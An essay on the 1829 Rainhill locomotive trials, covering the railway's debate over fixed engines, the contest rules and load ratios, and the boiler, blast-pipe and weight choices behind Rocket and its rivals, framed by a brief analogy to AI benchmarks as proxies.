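# The Rainhill Trials of 1829, the design of Rocket, and what they suggest for AI benchmarks

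## The railway's choice between locomotives and fixed engines

In the Rainhill Trials of October 1829, the Liverpool and Manchester Railway tested locomotives for a prize of £500. The railway was still under construction in the north-west of England, and its directors had not decided how to move trains along it. Each engine had to pull a load proportional to its own weight at ten miles an hour or more. *Rocket*, from Robert Stephenson's works in Newcastle, won, but heavier engines replaced it within about a year. Railway historians remember the trials for settling the case for steam locomotives. The trials are also an early, well-documented example of builders knowing which published tests others would use to judge their machines, as developers of artificial intelligence (AI) now routinely do.

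A proxy is something people measure in place of what they care about, as a school inspector might count examination passes in place of learning. An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare systems. The score is a proxy for how well a system would do on work outside the set. Goodhart's law, which the British economist Charles Goodhart put forward in 1975 with monetary policy in mind, holds that a measure stops working well once it becomes a target, because people who gain from a high number find ways to raise it without improving what it is meant to measure. A locomotive trial is also a proxy, since a railway needs years of haulage and the judges see a few days of running. This does not mean that the builders at Rainhill improved their trial results without improving their engines.

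### The line and its traffic

American cotton reached the mills of Manchester through the port of Liverpool, some thirty miles away. In 1824 the railway's promoters estimated that 1,000 tons of goods passed between the two towns each day, most of it by two waterways. The passage took 36 hours on average, including the wait at the wharf, and cost about 15 shillings a ton. The promoters offered to carry goods in four or five hours and to charge at least a third less. Stephenson, Locke and Booth's *Report to the Directors of the Liverpool and Manchester Railway* (1831), an American volume, collects their prospectus and the main papers in the dispute over motive power. These include a report by the engineer James Walker, a reply by the engineers Robert Stephenson and Joseph Locke, and a history of the line by Henry Booth, the company's secretary. All but Walker favoured locomotives, and Booth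 helped design *Rocket* and shared in the prize.

The railway was planned mainly for goods. Smiles wrote in *Lives of George and Robert Stephenson* that the promoters relied little on passengers and expected about 400 a day; the line was soon carrying 1,200. Booth, however, recalled that passengers were a valued part of the scheme well before the line opened. Even so, the engineers on both sides of the debate over locomotives and fixed engines based their calculations on tons of merchandise.

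Most of the route was flat enough to suit locomotives. Booth gave its ordinary slopes as no steeper than about 1 in 880, a rise of one foot for every 880 feet forward. The exceptions were the tunnel down to the Liverpool docks, where everyone expected to use ropes, and two slopes of 1 in 96, one on each side of Rainhill, each a mile and a half long.

### Two ways of using steam

A locomotive of the 1820s was a boiler on wheels. A fire, usually in a wide iron tube that ran through the water, produced steam. The steam pushed a piston in a cylinder, and rods from the piston turned the driving wheels. A wagon called the tender followed behind, carrying fuel and water. The boiler's supply of steam determined the engine's power, but the wheels' grip limited how much of that power could reach the rails. Booth estimated that on rails in their worst state a wheel would slip once the pull passed a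 twentieth of the weight resting on it. A heavier engine therefore gripped better, but it also wore out the track faster and used more of its power to move itself.

A fixed engine avoids that last drawback. It stands in a house beside the line and pulls the wagons by winding in a rope. On the "reciprocating" plan, patented by the Newcastle engineer Benjamin Thompson, a series of engines passed trains from one to the next. Each train drew a second rope behind it, which was used to pull traffic the other way.

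In 1828, using fixed engines to haul trains by rope was a reasonable choice. Tring Local History quotes the transport historian Philip Bagwell, who counted only 28 locomotives built by 1823, three of them by the Cornish pioneer Richard Trevithick, and none decisively better than horses. Locomotives on the colliery lines of the north-east ran at five or six miles an hour, mostly hauling coal downhill and empty wagons back. The Stockton and Darlington Railway, open since 1825, used locomotives, horses and fixed engines together. At Hetton colliery, near Sunderland, the owners had tried locomotives on the lower part of their railway and then replaced them with ropes.

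Two directors and Booth toured these lines in October 1828. They came home sure only that horses could not handle the expected traffic. Booth thought the choice between locomotives and fixed engines was no closer to being settled, though Stephenson and Locke recalled the party as leaning towards fixed engines.

### George Stephenson's estimate and his stake

George Stephenson, Robert's father and the company's engineer, had no such doubts. The *Deputation report*, in the company chairman's copy now held in the archive of the Institution of Mechanical Engineers (IMechE), contains the touring party's findings of 22 October and Stephenson's comments of 5 November. Stephenson estimated that moving 2,400 tons of goods a day would take either 54 fixed engines of 19 horsepower, at £1,200 each, or 48 locomotives, at £600 each. Carrying a ton the whole distance would cost 7.86 pence by fixed engine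 and 4.43 pence by locomotive (240 pence made a pound).

He also argued that breakdowns would be more disruptive with fixed engines, because one stoppage would halt the whole line. If each of the 54 engines failed once a year and took three hours to repair, the line would lose 162 hours a year, or thirteen and a half twelve-hour working days. A failed locomotive would hold up mainly its own train. A company could also buy locomotives a few at a time as trade grew, whereas a rope system had to be complete from end to end, and strong enough for the busiest years, before it could carry anything.

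These are good arguments, but Stephenson had a financial interest in the choice. In 1823 he, his son and two backers had founded Robert Stephenson and Company to build locomotives, and a railway that wanted 48 of them was a customer the firm badly needed to keep. The railway's directors sought an outside opinion.

### The Walker and Rastrick study

The directors hired Walker, a civil engineer from London, and John Rastrick of Stourbridge, who was building a locomotive for an American buyer. The two men met the board on 12 January 1829, spent the rest of the month visiting railways in Lancashire, Yorkshire and the north-east, and compared their calculations at Oxford in late February. They wrote separate reports, Walker's dated 7 March, but Walker recorded little or no difference of opinion between the two men.

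They designed an average locomotive on paper, worked out its load, and calculated how many the traffic would need. The engine had 10 horsepower, weighed about 8 tons (10½ with its tender), carried steam at 40 to 50 lb per square inch and cost £550. They set its speed at ten miles an hour because Walker thought a railway ought not to offer less, given what road coaches could do.

One horsepower lifts 33,000 lb one foot in a minute, which is the same as a pull of 150 lb at 2½ miles an hour. At ten miles an hour the pull is a quarter of that, 37½ lb, so ten horsepower gives 375 lb. Walker took the resistance of a vehicle on level rails as 1/180 of its weight, or about 12½ lb for each ton of 2,240 lb. The engine could therefore keep 30 tons moving, including its own 10½ tons. That left a load of 19½ tons, made up of 13 tons of goods and 6½ tons of wagons.

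On a slope of 1 in 96, gravity adds 2,240 ÷ 96, or 23⅓ lb a ton, and total resistance rises to nearly 36 lb a ton. The engine and tender alone then need a pull of 375.6 lb. At ten miles an hour, the model engine could barely climb to Rainhill with only its tender. Walker pointed out that adding a second engine would not help, because it too could barely move itself and its tender. At five miles an hour the available pull doubles, and the engine could take about 10½ tons of goods and wagons. Walker preferred to put fixed engines on the two slopes even if locomotives worked the rest of the line.

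To estimate the cost, Walker assumed 4,000 tons of goods a day, half in each direction. Carrying them 30 miles required 120,000 ton-miles of work. A locomotive making three 30-mile journeys a day with 13 tons did 1,170 ton-miles, so the line needed 102 locomotives constantly working. For every five in use, Walker allowed a sixth under repair. Each working locomotive cost £367 4s 4d a year: £55 16s for capital, assuming it lasted twenty years, £107 8s for repairs, and just over £204 for coal, wages and grease. The rope scheme needed engine stations about every mile and a half, most with two engines of 30 horsepower, to draw trains of 52 tons at twelve miles an hour between stops. Rope alone would cost more than £11,000 a year.

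| | Locomotives | Fixed engines |
|---|---|---|
| Capital (Walker) | £90,963 14s 3d | £100,862 1s |
| Yearly cost, with interest (Walker) | £43,471 | £33,294 11s 5d |
| Per ton of goods per mile (Walker) | 0.2787d | 0.2134d |
| Per ton, Liverpool to Manchester (Walker) | 8.36d | 6.40d |
| Per ton, Liverpool to Manchester (George Stephenson, 1828) | 4.43d | 7.86d |

Fixed engines cost about a tenth more to install and about a quarter less to run. Walker recommended them only if the company meant to equip the line for its full traffic at once. If it preferred to do this gradually, he advised locomotives, with fixed engines at the Rainhill slopes. He expected locomotives to improve more than fixed engines, and listed larger wheels, wrought-iron tyres and springs as changes since 1824.

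### Demonstrations and daily work

Walker and Stephenson disagreed mostly about what a locomotive could be relied on to do, and the evidence on this could mislead. Walker had figures for one engine, *Lancashire Witch*, which Stephenson had built for the Bolton and Leigh Railway. In an experiment it drew thirteen loaded wagons up a gentle slope at 8.8 miles an hour. This took nearly 24 horsepower, enough to pull 41 tons of goods at ten miles an hour on the level. In ordinary service it drew seven or eight wagons at six miles an hour, which took about 11 horsepower, enough to pull 15½ tons at ten miles an hour on the level. During the experiment the crew had fixed down the safety valve, which lets steam escape before the pressure grows dangerous, so nobody could tell what pressure had produced the result.

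Walker wrote that the best test of engines was "what they really do in their regular work", and he based his figure of 13 tons on engines in daily use at Darlington. One of them, built by Timothy Hackworth, was the strongest locomotive yet made. It averaged the equivalent of 16 tons of goods at ten miles an hour over summer and winter, and the smaller engines averaged about 12 tons.

Stephenson and Locke answered in February 1830, after Rocket had won the contest. They objected that an engine's performance in regular work depends on the railway as well as the engine. The Darlington engines ran on a single track, waited for wagons at both ends and had to climb short slopes far steeper than the average Walker had used. On those slopes they pulled 1,242 lb at four miles an hour, which by Walker's rule is equivalent to 497 lb at ten, a third more than he allowed his model. They also disputed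 the rule itself, which assumed that an engine had the same power at every speed. A locomotive's used steam went up the chimney and drew air through the fire, so an engine running faster burned its fuel harder, made more steam and had more power. They admitted that nobody yet knew how much more.

Walker's conclusion depended heavily on his estimates of engine loads and repair costs. If each engine had hauled the 15½ tons that he accepted as the everyday load of *Lancashire Witch*, the railway would have needed 87 engines instead of 102, saving about £5,500 a year at his own rates. Cutting repairs on those 87 from £107 to £50 each, as Stephenson and Locke proposed from the accounts of two railways, would have saved nearly £5,000 more. Together, these savings slightly exceed the £10,176 by which ropes were cheaper. The repair figure is the weaker of the two, because Walker had accounts from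 Hetton and Leeds that showed costs above his estimate. But the choice would have been close if the average engine had been only modestly better than those at Darlington.

### The decision of 20 April 1829

The directors received the reports on 9 March but, by Booth's account, were hardly closer to a decision. Most leaned towards locomotives, provided that someone could build one that was powerful enough but lighter than the usual 8 or 9 tons, a weight that damaged the rails. The railway's Act of Parliament also required engines that did not smoke. Walker had suggested offering a premium, or a promise of preference, to the maker whose engine was "upon experience, found to answer the best", and one director, a Mr Harrison, had been urging a public reward for some time. On 20 April the board resolved to offer £500 for the most improved locomotive, subject to stated conditions.

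The prize was smaller than Walker's price for a single engine. The contest was worth entering because of the orders that could follow, since Walker's locomotive scheme called for 123 engines and tenders, including spares, at a cost of £73,800. Walker had spoken of experience, but the directors settled for a trial. They had little choice, because the line would not open until September 1830 and they had no regular work to offer. The *Birmingham Gazette* had carried the announcement by 4 May, and builders had until October.

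## What the rules required and what they rewarded

Entrants had to satisfy two sets of rules, but only the first existed while they were designing their engines. In spring 1829 the directors published eight conditions of entry, the April stipulations, which described the engine they wanted. On 7 October, the day after the trials opened, the judges handed out a card with the October conditions, which set out how they would test the engines. The judges were Rastrick, Nicholas Wood of Killingworth colliery and John Kennedy, a Manchester industrialist.

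### The April stipulations

The directors' notice, reprinted in the Peel Web's *The Rainhill Trials, 1829*, began with a requirement from the railway's Act that an engine consume its own smoke. Builders dealt with this through their choice of fuel. According to Stephenson and colleagues, every engine burned coke, which gives off far less smoke than coal.

The second condition set the main task. An engine weighing six tons had to be able to draw 20 tons, including the tender, at ten miles an hour on level track "day by day", with steam at no more than 50 lb per square inch.

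Two more conditions dealt with the boiler. Each engine needed two safety valves, one of them out of the driver's reach, and the crew was not allowed to fasten down either while the engine was working. Each engine also needed a mercury gauge that showed pressures above 45 lb and blew out at 60 lb. The company reserved the right to test the boiler with water at up to 150 lb, three times the working pressure, without paying for any damage. The directors may have taken such care because Walker, in his report, had put more trust in a test of Hackworth's engine, whose valve had been free, than in the *Lancashire Witch* experiment. A valve out of the driver's reach made an engine safer and its results easier to compare with those of other engines.

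The engine could weigh at most six tons with its boiler full. It had to stand on springs and six wheels, though an engine of four and a half tons or less could run on four. Its chimney could rise no more than 15 feet above the ground. A five-ton engine had to pull only 15 tons, and lighter engines proportionately less. The directors added that "a Machine of less weight will be preferred", provided that it pulled its proportionate load.

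The last two conditions were commercial. Builders had to deliver their engines to the Liverpool end of the line by 1 October, though the directors later postponed the start to give them more time. The price of an accepted engine could not exceed £550, and builders had to take back any that the company rejected. In a footnote, the company gave the distance between the rails as 4 feet 8½ inches and promised fuel and water for the test.

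### The October conditions

The notice described the engine required but not how it would be tested. Tring Local History quotes Wood's explanation that the judges wrote their card because the directors had left this out. Stephenson and Locke gave a more immediate cause, a dispute on 6 October over how much *Novelty* should pull. *Novelty*, built by John Braithwaite and John Ericsson of London, carried its own fuel and water instead of pulling a tender.

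The judges weighed each engine with its boiler full of cold water and no fuel in the grate. They then assigned it a load of three times that weight, including the tender and its contents. The owner decided how much fuel and water to take for a 35-mile journey, and the judges measured both. They also meant to record the time and fuel needed to raise steam. Men pushed the train to the starting post, and the engine set off once its steam pressure reached 50 lb.

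The course was a mile and three-quarters long. An eighth of a mile at each end was for starting and stopping, which left a mile and a half for running at full speed. A trip was out and back, so ten trips made 35 miles, 30 of them at full speed. The judges treated this as a journey from Liverpool to Manchester. The engine then took on fresh fuel and water and made ten more trips, representing the journey home. Grace's Guide's *Rainhill Trials* includes a ninth condition that is missing from Stephenson and Locke's copy. If an engine could not carry enough fuel and water for ten trips, the time it spent refilling counted as part of its journey.

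An engine had to average at least ten miles an hour, but the wording left some doubt about whether the average included the slow running and stops at the ends. If it did, the engine had three and a half hours to cover 35 miles. If only the full-speed stretches counted, it had three hours for 30 miles, plus whatever time it spent at the ends.

The two journeys totaled 70 miles. Walker had expected a working locomotive to cover 90 miles a day, so the test was a little less than one day's work. It was long enough to expose an engine that could run well only briefly, but too short to show whether an engine would do the same work day after day, as the April stipulations required.

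### The load arithmetic

The load ratio is the assigned load divided by the engine's weight. In April it was three for engines of five tons or less, but 3.33 for an engine of six tons. In October it was three for every engine.

| Engine weight | April load (ratio) | October load (ratio) | Fewest wheels allowed | Power needed at 10 mph, October load |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 tons | 12 tons (3.0) | 12 tons (3.0) | 4 | 5.3 hp |
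| 4½ tons | 13½ tons (3.0) | 13½ tons (3.0) | 4 | 6.0 hp |
| 5 tons | 15 tons (3.0) | 15 tons (3.0) | 6 | 6.6 hp |
| 6 tons | 20 tons (3.33) | 18 tons (3.0) | 6 | 8.0 hp |

The last column applies Walker's figures for resistance and horsepower to the engine and its load together.

The April scale penalized the heaviest engines. A six-ton engine had to pull five tons more than a five-ton engine, and the notice gave no load for weights in between. The October rule cut the load for a six-ton engine by two tons, but nobody had brought one that heavy. The ratio of load to engine weight stayed the same for the engines at Rainhill. On 6 October, before the judges issued their card, *Rocket* had already run with 12¾ tons, three times its weight of 4¼ tons.

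### What a builder could gain

The notice set maximums for pressure, price and chimney height, but offered no reward for staying well below them. It also set a minimum speed of ten miles an hour. The load, however, depended on the engine's weight, so every hundredweight (a twentieth of a ton) the builder cut from the engine also cut three from the load it had to pull.

Extra pulling power earned no such credit. Suppose two engines each weighed four and a half tons, and at ten miles an hour one could pull 13½ tons and the other 27. The stronger engine could do the work of two on the railway, but at Rainhill both would pull 13½ tons and pass. The stronger one could still use its spare power to run faster. The judges timed every trip and measured fuel and water, and the prize was for the "most improved" engine, so they could favour a faster or more economical one, but they published no formula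 for doing so. The only preference the directors had put in writing was for a lighter engine.

Wikipedia's *Stephenson's Rocket* credits Stephenson with realising that the contest would favour a fast, light engine of only moderate hauling power. The rules support this view of the contest, though they don't show what he thought at the time.

Small loads also made locomotives look costly to run. In its official test *Rocket* made up a quarter of the 17-ton train. It burned 0.91 lb of coke for every ton moved one mile, but 1.63 lb for every ton of wagons and their contents. Stephenson and Locke calculated that in a train of about 37 tons the second figure would have fallen to 1.13 lb, nearly a third less, assuming that fuel use rose in proportion to total weight. As advocates of locomotives they had good reason to make this point, but it is fair, because a heavier train spreads the weight of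 the engine and tender over more goods.

The builders had little reason to save weight in the tender, because it counted towards the assigned load. An engine that needed a ton more coke and water pulled a ton less of the stones the judges used as cargo.

The level course also required little grip. Moving an engine and three times its weight on the level takes a pull of 4/180, or 1/45, of the engine's weight. Booth's limit for the pull was a twentieth of the weight on the driving wheels, so an engine could pass with less than half its weight on them. On the two Rainhill slopes, the same train would need a pull of about a sixteenth of the engine's weight, which is beyond Booth's limit even for an engine that drives all its wheels. A builder who thought only of the test could give up some grip to save weight, even though grip mattered on the line's hills.

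The four-wheel threshold gave builders another reason to keep their engines light. An engine slightly over four and a half tons needed a third axle with its own wheels and springs, which increased the engine's weight and therefore its load. A builder whose design came out at 4 tons 12 cwt would usually have done better to trim 2 cwt than to add an axle.

The weights at entry fit this reasoning. Pole, in *Life of Robert Stephenson*, lists *Novelty* at 3 tons 15 cwt, *Rocket* at 4 tons 3 cwt and Hackworth's *Sans Pareil* at 4 tons 8½ cwt. *Sans Pareil*'s listed weight was only 1½ cwt below the threshold, and the judges later weighed the engine and found it was over. Physick (2011), in *Rainhill Trials*, notes that no engine at the trials had more than four wheels. The threshold probably influenced the builders, but the stated preference for light engines also encouraged them to keep weight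 down, and we can't distinguish the two effects from the weights alone.

### Where the numbers came from

Several figures in the April stipulations match the model engine in Walker's report.

| | Walker's model engine | April stipulations |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | 10 mph | at least 10 mph |
| Steam pressure | 40 to 50 lb | at most 50 lb |
| Price | £550 | at most £550 |
| Engine weight | about 8 tons | at most 6 tons |
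| Load, tender included | 22 tons | 20 tons for a 6-ton engine |
| Load ratio | 2.75 | 3.33 at 6 tons, 3.0 at 5 tons or less |

Walker gave the load as 19½ tons of goods and wagons. The 2½-ton tender brings the total to 22 tons, which is the figure to compare with the Rainhill loads. The directors were therefore asking for an engine three-quarters as heavy that could pull nearly the same train.

Only the load has a documented link to the report. Stephenson and Locke wrote that Walker and Rastrick had "no doubt" influenced the directors in setting the loads. This is a contemporary opinion rather than a record of the board's reasoning, but Stephenson and Locke were close to the company. For speed, pressure and price, the evidence is that the figures in the rules match those in the report. All three are unlikely to match by chance, and £550 is an unusually specific sum. The ratio of three and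 the threshold of four and a half tons have no counterpart in Walker's model, and their origin is unknown.

Walker's views may also have inspired the idea of tying load to weight. He held that a more powerful engine would have to cost more, weigh more and burn more fuel, in proportion to its power. If that were true, a fixed ratio would test large and small engines equally, and there would be little point in finding out how much a strong engine could pull. Stephenson and Locke replied that the experiments at Rainhill and afterwards had decisively disproved this. Once builders could increase an engine's power without increasing its weight proportionally, a load based on weight alone no longer measured well what the engine could do.

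### Whether the weight limit protected the rails

The notice gave no reason for the weight limit. The best evidence that it was meant to protect the track is the directors' earlier wish for an engine light enough to spare the rails. If that was its purpose, a builder who met the limit was improving his engine for service on the railway as well as for the contest.

The wheel rule also looks as though it was written with the track in mind, since a rail has to bear the weight of each wheel as it passes. A six-ton engine on six wheels puts an average of one ton on each wheel, and a four-and-a-half-ton engine on four wheels puts 1⅛ tons on each. A five-ton engine on four wheels, which the rule excluded, would have put 1¼ tons on each. A modern web page, *Stephenson's Rocket and the Rainhill Trials*, treats four and a half tons as the limit for every engine and explains it as a way to avoid overloading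 the rails. That explanation is plausible, but the limit applied only to engines on four wheels, and the notice allowed heavier ones on six.

There is also evidence that the rails could carry more than six tons. Walker inspected the line in January 1829 and thought its rails, among other things, far superior to anything yet built. He proposed an eight-ton engine for it and suggested that a stronger one on six wheels might suit the railway better. Within about a year of the trials, the company was using engines heavier than six tons. The directors probably chose the six-ton limit to reduce wear, not because the track could bear no more.

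Even for that purpose, the rule was only a rough proxy, because it limited the total weight and the number of wheels but not the weight on any one axle. According to Wikipedia's article, *Rocket*'s driving axle carried just over 2½ tons, more than an axle of *Sans Pareil*, even though *Rocket* met the weight rule and the heavier *Sans Pareil* broke it.

### The load for *Novelty*

The October conditions counted a tender as part of the load. They allowed engines without one "a proportionate deduction" but did not explain how to calculate it. *Novelty* had no tender, so the judges had to decide how much of its weight was engine and how much was fuel and water.

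On 7 October *Novelty* pulled 11 tons 5 cwt, according to a *Mechanics' Magazine* report that Tring Local History quotes. That is three times the engine's weight, which Pole lists as 3 tons 15 cwt, with no deduction. By 10 October, when *Novelty* was due for its official test, the judges had changed their method. They left the water and its tank out of the engine's weight, which reduced it to 3 tons 1 cwt, and used *Rocket* as the standard for setting the load.

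*Rocket* weighed 85 cwt, so its assigned load was 255 cwt. Its tender, with fuel and water, accounted for 64 cwt of this. The remaining 191 cwt was its useful load, the part that would earn a railway money. The judges gave *Novelty* the same useful load for its weight:

61 × 191 ÷ 85 = 137 cwt, or 6 tons 17 cwt.

Each engine could carry its fuel and water in its own way. This was a reasonable way to compare *Novelty* and *Rocket* as carriers of goods, but it made *Novelty*'s task lighter. *Novelty* weighed about 77 cwt with its tank, water and fuel, but the judges counted its weight as about 61 cwt. Its whole train came to 214 cwt, or 3.5 times that lower figure. *Rocket*'s train came to 340 cwt, exactly four times its weight.

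The judges could instead have treated *Novelty*'s 16 cwt of tank, water and fuel as a tender. Three times 61 cwt is 183 cwt, and subtracting the 16 cwt leaves a useful load of 167 cwt. Both engines would then have moved four times their own weight, and *Novelty* would have pulled 30 cwt more than the judges asked of it. The difference arose because *Rocket*'s tender weighed three-quarters as much as the engine. By taking *Rocket*'s useful load as the standard, the judges gave *Novelty* a similar allowance, although it carried far less fuel and water for its size.

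## How Rocket and its rivals were designed

To stay under four and a half tons, a builder had to get plenty of steam from a small boiler. *Rocket* did this with many narrow tubes, a separate firebox and a jet of used steam in the chimney. Robert Stephenson's letters to Booth from August and September 1829 describe how he built it. Rastrick measured the engine on 5 October, the day before the trials opened.

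### The boiler and firebox

*Pages 18 and 19 of the Notebook of John Urpeth Rastrick* records a boiler 6 feet long and 3 feet 4 inches across, with plates a quarter of an inch thick. Twenty-five copper tubes, each 3 inches in diameter, ran its length. Hot gas from the fire passed through the tubes to the chimney, heating the water around them.

Earlier locomotives usually had one wide flue, and much of the gas went up the chimney without coming near the metal. Twenty-five 3-inch tubes have the same total cross-section as one 15-inch flue, about 177 square inches. But their combined circumference is 236 inches, compared with 47 for the single flue, so each foot of boiler has five times as much hot metal touching the water.

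Nicholas Wood, in *Engineers and Mechanics Encyclopedia 1839*, compared *Rocket* with older engines that had a 22-inch flue. *Rocket*'s tubes gave it 117.8 square feet of heating surface, against 29.75 in the older engines. It used 11.7 lb of coke to turn a cubic foot of water into steam, 36 per cent less fuel than the older engines, assuming that coke and coal give equal heat.

The boiler was also light. In a letter to Booth on 3 August, Stephenson estimated the weight of each part, and his figures for the empty boiler, tubes and firebox add up to about 20½ cwt. Later that month he told Booth that Hackworth's finished boiler weighed 43 or 44 cwt. The letters appear in a collection headed *Copy of a letter sent by George Stephenson to the directors*.

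In a single-flue engine the fire burned inside the flue, but *Rocket*'s 3-inch tubes were too narrow to hold a fire. The historian Michael Bailey explains in *Rocket's engineering excellence* that Stephenson put the fire in a separate box behind the boiler. The sides and top of the box were made of two layers of copper plate with water between them. This water took up heat directly from the glowing coke, and two short pipes carried the steam into the boiler. By Wood's figures, this gave *Rocket* 20 square feet of surface facing the fire, compared with 11½ in the older engines, even though its grate was smaller.

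The boiler was hard to clean, a drawback that two days of running could not reveal. Rastrick warned that removing sediment would be "a tedious and difficult Operation", and that nobody could properly remove scale from inside the boiler without taking it apart. How often this would be necessary depended on the water and could only be learned from experience.

### The exhaust blast

Tubes that extract more heat also weaken the fire's draught, because cooler gas rises less strongly up the chimney. Stephenson overcame this by sending the used steam from each cylinder up the chimney through its own pipe. The jets of steam carried the gas along and drew fresh air through the fire, and this effect grew stronger as the engine ran faster. Wood thought the tubes would have been much less useful without this blast. Pole added that the blast also depended on the boiler, since only a boiler that kept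 the cylinders supplied with steam could produce a strong and regular jet.

Wood and Stephenson disagreed about how strong *Rocket*'s blast was. Wood wrote that the openings of the two pipes were too wide to produce a forceful jet. Stephenson, in *Essay by Robert Stephenson on the construction of the Rocket locomotive*, insisted that he had narrowed both pipes "very considerably". He wrote the essay to help Smiles write a biography of George Stephenson, and was defending his father against the claim that Hackworth had invented the blast. Wood had less at stake, so his account is probably more reliable.

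Engineers had sent used steam up the chimney since the earliest colliery locomotives, though Pole thought it had little effect at their low speeds. Hackworth's supporters cited a letter of July 1828 as evidence that George Stephenson was still using bellows then (Science Museum Group, *Letter from George Stephenson, Liverpool to Timothy Hackworth, New Shildon*). On 13 August 1829, with *Rocket* half built, George wrote to Newcastle about an exhaust pipe he had tried on another engine. It reached nearly to the top of the chimney and worked less well than one placed lower down. Pole argued that a man who had long understood the blast would hardly have tried this, and concluded that George grasped its full value only that summer. According to Bailey, Robert's firm was also still experimenting, and attached a gauge to *Rocket*'s chimney to compare blast pipes.

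### Cylinders, wheels and grip

*Rocket* had two cylinders, one on each side at the back of the boiler, each 8 inches across with a 16½-inch stroke. They sloped down towards the large front wheels, and their piston rods drove those wheels through cranks. Most earlier engines had upright cylinders, whose thrust made the engine sway.

Rastrick estimated the engine's power from these measurements. At ten miles an hour, the driving wheels, 4 feet 8½ inches in diameter, turned about 59½ times a minute, and each piston travelled about 164 feet in that time. At an average pressure of 20 lb per square inch on the pistons, the two cylinders gave 10 horsepower, and at 25 lb they gave 12.45. The model engine in Walker's report, which Stephenson and colleagues reprinted, also had 10 horsepower but weighed about 8 tons, nearly twice as much as *Rocket*.

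The test called for much less power than this. At 12½ lb of resistance a ton, *Rocket* needed 5.66 horsepower to move itself and its load. Rastrick calculated in November that the engine should have pulled 25¾ tons, six times its own weight. George Stephenson told him that the improved carriages at Rainhill had a resistance of under 8 lb a ton, and at 8 lb the load would have been ten times the engine's weight. Rastrick wrote that he was "completely at a Loss to comprehend" why the directors had settled on three times. Stephenson and Locke later claimed that Rastrick and Walker had influenced the choice of loads, but this private note suggests that Rastrick, at least, had not recommended the ratio.

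*Rocket* also rolled more easily than older engines. Axle friction slows an engine less when the axle is thin relative to the wheel. The wheels on the Darlington and Killingworth engines were 12 times the diameter of their axles, while *Rocket*'s driving wheels were more than 17 times the diameter of theirs. Rastrick estimated from this difference that *Rocket*'s resistance was 8.63 lb a ton, down from 12½ lb on the older engines.

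*Rocket* drove only its front pair of wheels, so the weight on the small rear pair did not add to its grip. When the judges weighed the engine on 8 October, Rastrick recorded 2 tons 12¼ cwt on the driving wheels out of a total of 4 tons 5 cwt, or about 61 per cent.

That was enough for the contest. By Booth's rule for rails in their worst state, *Rocket* could pull with a force equal to a twentieth of the weight on its driving wheels, or 293 lb, and its 17-ton train needed about 213 lb on the level. Rastrick's estimate of 10 horsepower gives a pull of 375 lb at ten miles an hour, but on bad rails the wheels would have slipped before the engine reached that pull. *Rocket* could therefore have pulled about 19 tons behind it on the level, compared with nearly 26 if all four wheels had been driven. On a slope of 1 in 96 in the same conditions, it could have pulled less than 4 tons, little more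 than its own tender.

Good rails gave more grip. On 5 September Stephenson told Booth about a trial run at Killingworth, where *Rocket* had pulled five four-ton wagons, its tender and forty men up a gentle slope at eight miles an hour. By Walker's figures, moving just the engine and wagons would have taken a pull equal to about a fourteenth of the weight on the driving wheels.

### Who contributed what

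Both Wood and Pole credited Booth with suggesting the tubes. In Pole's account, George Stephenson sent his son the first sketch of the boiler from Liverpool, with a letter explaining it. The French engineer Marc Seguin was also developing a boiler with many tubes. Pole named him as a rival claimant to the idea but regarded Booth as the man who had made it practical.

Robert Stephenson had to build a boiler that did not leak. Pole wrote that the first tubes, screwed into the boiler ends, sprayed water when the firm tested them under pressure. Stephenson then bored holes to fit the tubes exactly and drove steel rings into the tube ends, which forced the copper tight against the holes. According to the letters to Booth, the end of the boiler also bulged by three-sixteenths of an inch at 70 lb per square inch, straining the joints, so Stephenson added five metal stays to hold the ends together.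 George Phipps helped with the drawings and calculations. Stephenson also relied on the factory's superintendent, Hutchinson, whom he called "the oracle".

Robert Stephenson wrote in his essay that his father, George, "did not really attend much to the Rocket" and that he had directed all the work himself. Bailey also names Robert as the designer, because George was fully occupied with building the railway, though Robert kept him informed.

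### Four other answers to the same rules

Timothy Hackworth's *Sans Pareil* was a smaller version of the engines he had built for colliery traffic. Its single flue ran through the boiler and back, so the fire and chimney were at the same end. Rastrick measured a boiler 4 feet 2 inches across, with plates seven-sixteenths of an inch thick. Hackworth had also tried to save weight. Stephenson reported that Hackworth had shortened the boiler and surrounded the part of the flue that stuck out with a narrow water jacket. But at the official weighing Rastrick recorded 4 tons 15½ cwt, 5½ cwt over the limit for a four-wheeled engine.

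Rods linked *Sans Pareil*'s two pairs of wheels, so its whole weight helped them grip the rails. By Booth's rule, the wheels could exert a pull of 535 lb on bad rails without slipping, more than the cylinders could supply at ten miles an hour even on Rastrick's more generous estimate. This grip made it better suited than *Rocket* to a slippery hill. Its cylinders stood upright, and their thrust would have worked against springs. Hackworth fitted none, although the rules required them. He also used a very strong blast, which threw burning coke out of the chimney once the engine reached 12 or 13 miles an hour. Wood thought this would be easy to correct.

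Braithwaite and Ericsson built steam fire engines, and *Novelty* looked much like one. They reportedly heard of the contest only seven weeks before it began. The Hopkin Thomas Project's *Braithwaite And Ericsson's "Novelty", 1829* describes an upright firebox surrounded by water and attached to a horizontal boiler about 12 feet long. Bellows worked by the engine blew air into a sealed space under the grate. Hot gas from the fire then passed three times along the boiler through a single folded flue, which narrowed from 4 inches to 3.

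This gave the gas a long path in a very light engine, but *Novelty*'s flue had only a twenty-fifth of the outlet area of *Rocket*'s tubes, so the bellows had to force the gas through. Wood thought this method might use less fuel in theory, though the bellows took some of the engine's power. He also found that the flue was so close to the top of the boiler that escaping steam could keep water off the hot metal, which might then collapse. The builders rated *Novelty* at eight horsepower, but Rastrick calculated 5.7 at most.

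| | *Rocket* | *Sans Pareil* | *Novelty* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight the judges used | 4 tons 5 cwt | 4 tons 15½ cwt | 3 tons 1 cwt |
| Cylinders (diameter × stroke) | 8 × 16½ in | 7 × 18 in | 6 × 12 in |
| Driven wheels | 2 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Path of the hot gas | 25 straight tubes | one wide flue, out and back | one narrow flue, folded |
| Source of draught | used steam | used steam | bellows |
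| Estimated power at 10 mph | 10 hp | 8.7 hp | 4.6 hp |
| Power needed for engine and load | 5.7 hp | 6.4 hp | 3.6 hp |

Rastrick estimated the power of each engine at a pressure of 20 lb per square inch on the pistons. The last row uses his figure of 12½ lb per ton for resistance. By these estimates, all three engines had enough power, but *Rocket* had by far the most to spare.

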